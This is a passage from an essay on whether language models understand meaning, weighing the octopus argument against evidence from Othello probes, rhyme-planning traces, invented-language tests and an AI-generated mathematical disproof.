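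This gap doesn't settle who won the panel. Children might need fewer words because they also learn from people and objects, because human brains are better prepared for language, or both. Wang and colleagues ask more directly what a network can learn from a sample of one child's experience. If a network could learn to talk as a child does from the words alone, Manning's side would have a much better case.

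For now, "so r u" holds up as a claim that people predict words when they listen, though the brain recordings are weaker evidence than they first seemed. Nobody has shown that predicting words is all people do when they speak, and the man who wanted tea is a reason to doubt that it is.

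## Do language models understand?

Bender and Koller's octopus never learns what a coconut is, because nothing sent over the telegraph cable connects the word to the fruit. Their critics mostly agree that the octopus is missing something, but think it still grasps some meaning.

### Replies to the octopus argument

Christopher Manning, who argued with Bender on the Seattle panel, had published his own account of meaning a few months earlier in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022). He argues that a word's meaning comes from a network of connections between the word and other things, which may be objects or other words. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one knows part of what the word means, and would know more after hearing one played. Someone who has only heard that it resembles an oboe also knows part of the meaning. So does someone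 who has only read a story in which shehnai players perform at a house before a wedding and a man dislikes the sound, and this reader may know something that the person who held the instrument does not. On this definition, Manning writes, "there can be no doubt" that language models learn meanings, though often very incomplete ones.

The shehnai example slightly overstates the case for the models. Manning's reader has been to weddings and heard pipes, so she can soon connect the word to things she has experienced, while the octopus can connect words only to other words. Manning's definition includes connections between words, but the example doesn't show that they would be enough on their own.

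Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models could understand language. They reply to the octopus argument by disputing that a word gets its meaning from reference, its link to objects in the world. People understand "justice" though there is no object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" though no such machine can exist. People could also recognize a postage stamp made of glass, or one larger than a house, without having considered such stamps before. Something is a stamp, roughly, if someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery in the case of a stamp. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory.

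These examples work better against theories that base meaning on reference than against Bender and Koller, who defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. A judge who says "justice" has something in mind to convey, whether or not justice is an object. But Piantadosi and Hill also dispute the octopus argument's third step, that no learner can get from expressions to meanings. They argue that people's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so a learner might infer the relations among those concepts from the text, much as physicists inferred gravity from the movements of the moon. Whether a model has done this depends on how its internal states relate to each other, which nobody can determine from a description of its training data. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks some of the meaning of "coconut", including what a coconut looks like.

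Part of the dispute is about the word "understand". *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) separates understanding as a mapping between form and meaning from understanding as reliability, where one party can count on the other to respond in a certain way. Suppose the octopus had given good advice in the bear emergency and in every other emergency for ten years. It would understand English by the reliability standard, and on Manning's account it would understand a good deal, with gaps. Bender and Koller would say that such success is impossible without the mapping. That is an empirical prediction, and it doesn't depend on how "understand" is defined.

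### A board inside the model

The 2021 definition rests on several claims that researchers can examine separately. One is that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Bender and colleagues inferred this from the training data. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested the inference using the board game Othello, a world small enough to check completely.

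In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colors of discs across the board, which change with every move. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games, each written as a list of the squares played. The moves were legal but otherwise random, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board.

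On new games, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for the board inside the network:

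1. Run a game through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction.
2. Train a separate small program, called a probe, to work out from those numbers whether each square is black, white or empty.
3. Test the probe on positions left out of its training.
4. Alter the activations until the probe reports a different color for one square, let the model carry on, and see whether its predicted moves fit the altered board.

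At best, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The fourth step matters more, because a probe might find information that the model never uses. In 1,000 test cases, the altered model's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, and which therefore could not have appeared in the model's training data. The average for these was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 if the predictions had not changed.

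This is good evidence that a system trained only on sequences can build a representation of the situation behind them and use it. Later work has mostly strengthened that evidence. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that their internal features closely matched one another. They offered this result as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. With the most training data, all seven models made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to between about 3% and 6% when they had to produce two moves in a row.

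Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained small models on two games at once. In one pair, the games had the same rules but the names of the squares were scrambled. The model's internal boards for the two games had a similarity of about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is identical. A single rotation of the numbers representing one board raised the similarity to 0.98, whereas random sets of numbers reached only 0.68. The model had learned one structure and used it under both sets of names.

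Both sides can cite that result. The structure is clearly more than a record of which names follow which, and Piantadosi and Hill would call it a large part of meaning. But it fits either set of names equally well, and nothing in it connects a name to a particular square on a physical board. Bender and Koller would still ask how the model gets from the structure to the board.

A model can also predict well without finding the structure that a scientist would want. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then gave it small amounts of new information and studied how it extrapolated, reasoning that this reveals what a model has learned. Its extrapolations showed no tendency toward Newton's mechanics, and the force law that best fit its answers was nonsense.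 In Othello, they found that models tended to extrapolate from which moves were legal next. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure on orbits persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data, and likens such a model to Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, rather than Newton, who explained them.

So training on sequences sometimes produces a world model and sometimes doesn't, and researchers have to examine a model to find out. The 2021 inference from the data alone was too quick. The artist Eryk Salvaggio defends a narrower version of the claim in *🎯🦜* (2026), a line-by-line reading of the definition. He accepts that a language model has a model of its own closed world, built from the way people speak, but denies that this is a model of our world. In his view, even a chatbot that checks a live train timetable is only responding to more text. This seems too strict. A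 station clerk who checks the same timetable on a screen also gets her information as text, and nobody doubts that she is talking about the train. She has stood on a platform, but then the relevant difference is her experience, not the fact that the chatbot gets its information as text.

### Planning a rhyme

Bender and colleagues also described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested something close to this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), tracing which internal features of the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, led to which outputs. One case was a rhyming couplet in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the second line ends with "rabbit".

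A program that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line might easily be left with no rhyming word that fit. Anthropic's researchers found features for "rabbit" already active before Claude began the second line, though the company says they had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme.

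A commenter who had worked on the research gives a smaller example in the LessWrong discussion *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it must already have selected a word that starts with a vowel. Looking at least one word ahead therefore helps a model predict the next word well.

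The model still produces one word at a time, and it may still draw each one by chance. But the odds for each word in the second line depend on a later word that the model hasn't produced yet, so "haphazardly" is wrong for this case. The tracing method captures only part of what goes on inside the model, and planning a couplet is much simpler than planning a novel. Even so, one clear case shows that a next-word predictor can work toward a later word.

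Planning a rhyme differs from wanting to tell somebody something. Piantadosi and Hill distinguish two senses of intent. They say a system has semantic intent if its words come from an internal representation of what they mean, and they think language models have this. Pragmatic intent requires planning what an utterance will achieve, which they think large models probably do in an implicit and less sophisticated way. Neither sense includes accountability, which Bender and colleagues had suggested as a test. The model that wrote about the rabbit isn't accountable to anybody for what it writes, although Anthropic might be.

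Finally, the definition denies that a language model's text is grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, and Salvaggio finds this denial the hardest to accept. Companies use people's ratings of answers to adjust their models, so the text results from a long effort to suit an imagined reader. That is some reason to expect a model of readers inside the network, but finding it would take an experiment like the one on Othello.

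### Invented languages

"Without any reference to meaning" is the hardest part of the definition to test, because in ordinary text the meaningful continuation is usually also the familiar one. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to separate meaning from familiarity. They described the rules of invented languages to language models without giving examples, and chose rules whose correct output looks nothing like normal text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without its step-by-step "thinking" mode, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each of these five set-ups.

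One set of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw". In the first condition, models had to write an ordinary English story. In another, the prompt contained a list of rare pairs, but the story still had to be in ordinary English. In the last, the prompt presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language, and models had to write a story in that language. If models merely echo the prompt, the last two conditions should give similar results. The table shows the rare pairs as a share of all letter pairs in the median output.

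| Set-up | English story, no list | English story, list shown | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, no thinking | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, thinking | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The figure for Qwen with thinking is misleadingly low because its output includes a long stretch of reasoning in English. Without that reasoning, its share was 62.9%. Llama's result is weak, and the difference between its last two conditions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

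The translation tasks were much harder. In one, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first invented language and the future tense in the second, so a model that copied the endings would get the tenses wrong. Another task combined about 17 rules and required an answer in digits and punctuation that shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen with thinking had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it sometimes got the answer exactly right. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 telltale strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts.

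An exact translation under 17 unfamiliar rules is very hard to explain by the tendency of some symbols to appear together. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that they have refuted the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", the claim that such surface patterns can explain everything a model does. They add that their results are "not evidence of human-equivalent understanding".

Bender and Koller could accept all of the study's results. Turning "-qw" into a future tense requires knowledge of how the phrase "future tense" relates to other expressions, which is knowledge about language. It doesn't require connecting any word to an actual time, such as next Tuesday. The results fit Piantadosi and Hill's account of meaning very well and don't contradict the octopus argument's definition of meaning.

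Llama's result, the worst of the five, is also hard to interpret. Zimmerman and colleagues included it as a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, so it is the closest of the five to what the 2021 paper described. It did show some rule-following on the easier tasks. Its failures may mean that it had little grasp of the rules, or just that it hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

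### A new proof

Bender has made the point about chance more strongly since 2021. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball.

Mathematics is a good place to check this, because a long proof is either right or wrong. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Huiberts calls it one of the two big open problems in optimization. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat faces and straight edges, in any number of dimensions. On a cube, a path of at most three edges connects any two corners. The conjecture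 was that, on every polyhedron, the shortest path between any two corners is never longer than some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. The AI-generated proof shows that no such polynomial exists, as the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...*, and it passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

A Magic 8 Ball would not produce such a result. If each step of a proof had an even chance of being right, a 100-step proof would be right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Bender may have meant only that nothing in a language model's basic training is designed to make its output true, so true output is a lucky by-product. That is a fairer point, but output that is true this reliably needs an explanation other than luck.

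The proof must be a remix in one sense, since it combines symbols and methods that mathematicians already had, but human proofs do that too. It can't be a remix of pieces of existing answers to the question, because there were none.

The disproof is strong evidence against "haphazardly" but only moderate evidence against "without any reference to meaning", because mathematics is the subject in which a system can achieve the most using form alone. Lean, for example, checks proofs by applying rules to symbols, and nobody thinks it understands polyhedra. But finding the right proof among so many wrong ones presumably requires some representation of how the shapes behave, which Piantadosi and Hill would count as meaning.

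### More than next-word prediction

The octopus argument covers systems that learn from form alone, but current chatbots have had other training too. Kelsey Piper makes this point in The Argument using GPT-2, which has had only the basic training. When she asked it who was president in 1880, it continued her sentence with invented political history, because questions in ordinary text often aren't followed by their answers. Developers of today's chatbots add instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what a prompt asks, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that are accurate or that users like.

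A reader objected in the comments that this later training only shifts the probabilities, and that every language model is still a next-token predictor. Piper and her reader are both right. The model still outputs probabilities for the next token, but after reinforcement learning those probabilities favor words that lead to answers people rated highly, and no longer estimate how a typical text would continue.

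In the octopus example, suppose A could rate each of O's replies, and gave low marks whenever a catapult built to O's instructions fell apart. O would then be getting information about catapults as well as about English. Bender and Koller had already granted that unit tests and photographs give a learner more than form, and ratings from people who know what the words mean seem to do the same. O would still have no direct contact with coconuts, but step 2 of the argument, that the training data contains only expressions, no longer describes the systems that most people use.

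Piper goes too far when she mocks the view that intelligence requires a body by pointing to Stephen Hawking. Hawking had a body and lived in it for two decades before he became ill. The February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues, which Bender criticized, has a similar weakness. Some people understand the world without a particular sense or ability, but that doesn't show that a system could understand it without any of them.

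### Can evidence count against the phrase?

On 25 March 2025, in California, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who led a 2023 paper claiming to see "sparks" of general intelligence in language models. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence from data that companies don't hide. She argued that putting text in and getting text out only tests how closely a system models its training data, though it may look like reasoning. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks don't show understanding. He thought that people can judge it only by questioning a system and seeing how deep it can go, and that the answer is partly parrot and partly spark.

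Bender's demand for open data is reasonable, because without that data nobody outside a company can be sure that a test question wasn't in the training text. The demand implies that some evidence could settle whether language models understand. But in May 2026, Bender took a different position, writing that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis that tests could refute.

In March 2026, Margaret Mitchell drew a useful distinction between language models and whole AI systems. A system that writes proofs, checks them with Lean and tries again has parts that the 2021 paper never described. The distinction leaves open whether the language model inside the system, which still has to produce the proofs, understands what it writes.

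Bender is right that nobody can refute a definition. But applying a definition to something makes a claim that evidence can refute, as a marriage certificate would refute "Tom is a bachelor". Bender and colleagues may define a stochastic parrot however they like, but calling ChatGPT one means claiming that it joins words haphazardly and without any reference to meaning. The rhyme and the proof are evidence against "haphazardly". Whether there is evidence against the rest depends on what "meaning" is. If it includes relations among concepts, the experiments on Othello and invented languages are evidence against the claim. If it requires a link to things outside language, those experiments are not evidence against the claim, but evidence about what else a system learned from still is.

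Bender could use "stochastic parrot" to mean only that a system was trained on text to predict the next word. No experiment on the finished model could then refute the description, but it would no longer be a claim about whether the model understands, which is how most people read it.

In the same May 2026 statement, Bender grants a very thin kind of understanding to models trained on images as well as text. Piper describes giving Claude a screenshot of a crashed video game and says it read the error message and fixed the fault. If Claude learned to do that from images paired with text, then by Bender's account it has this thin kind of understanding.
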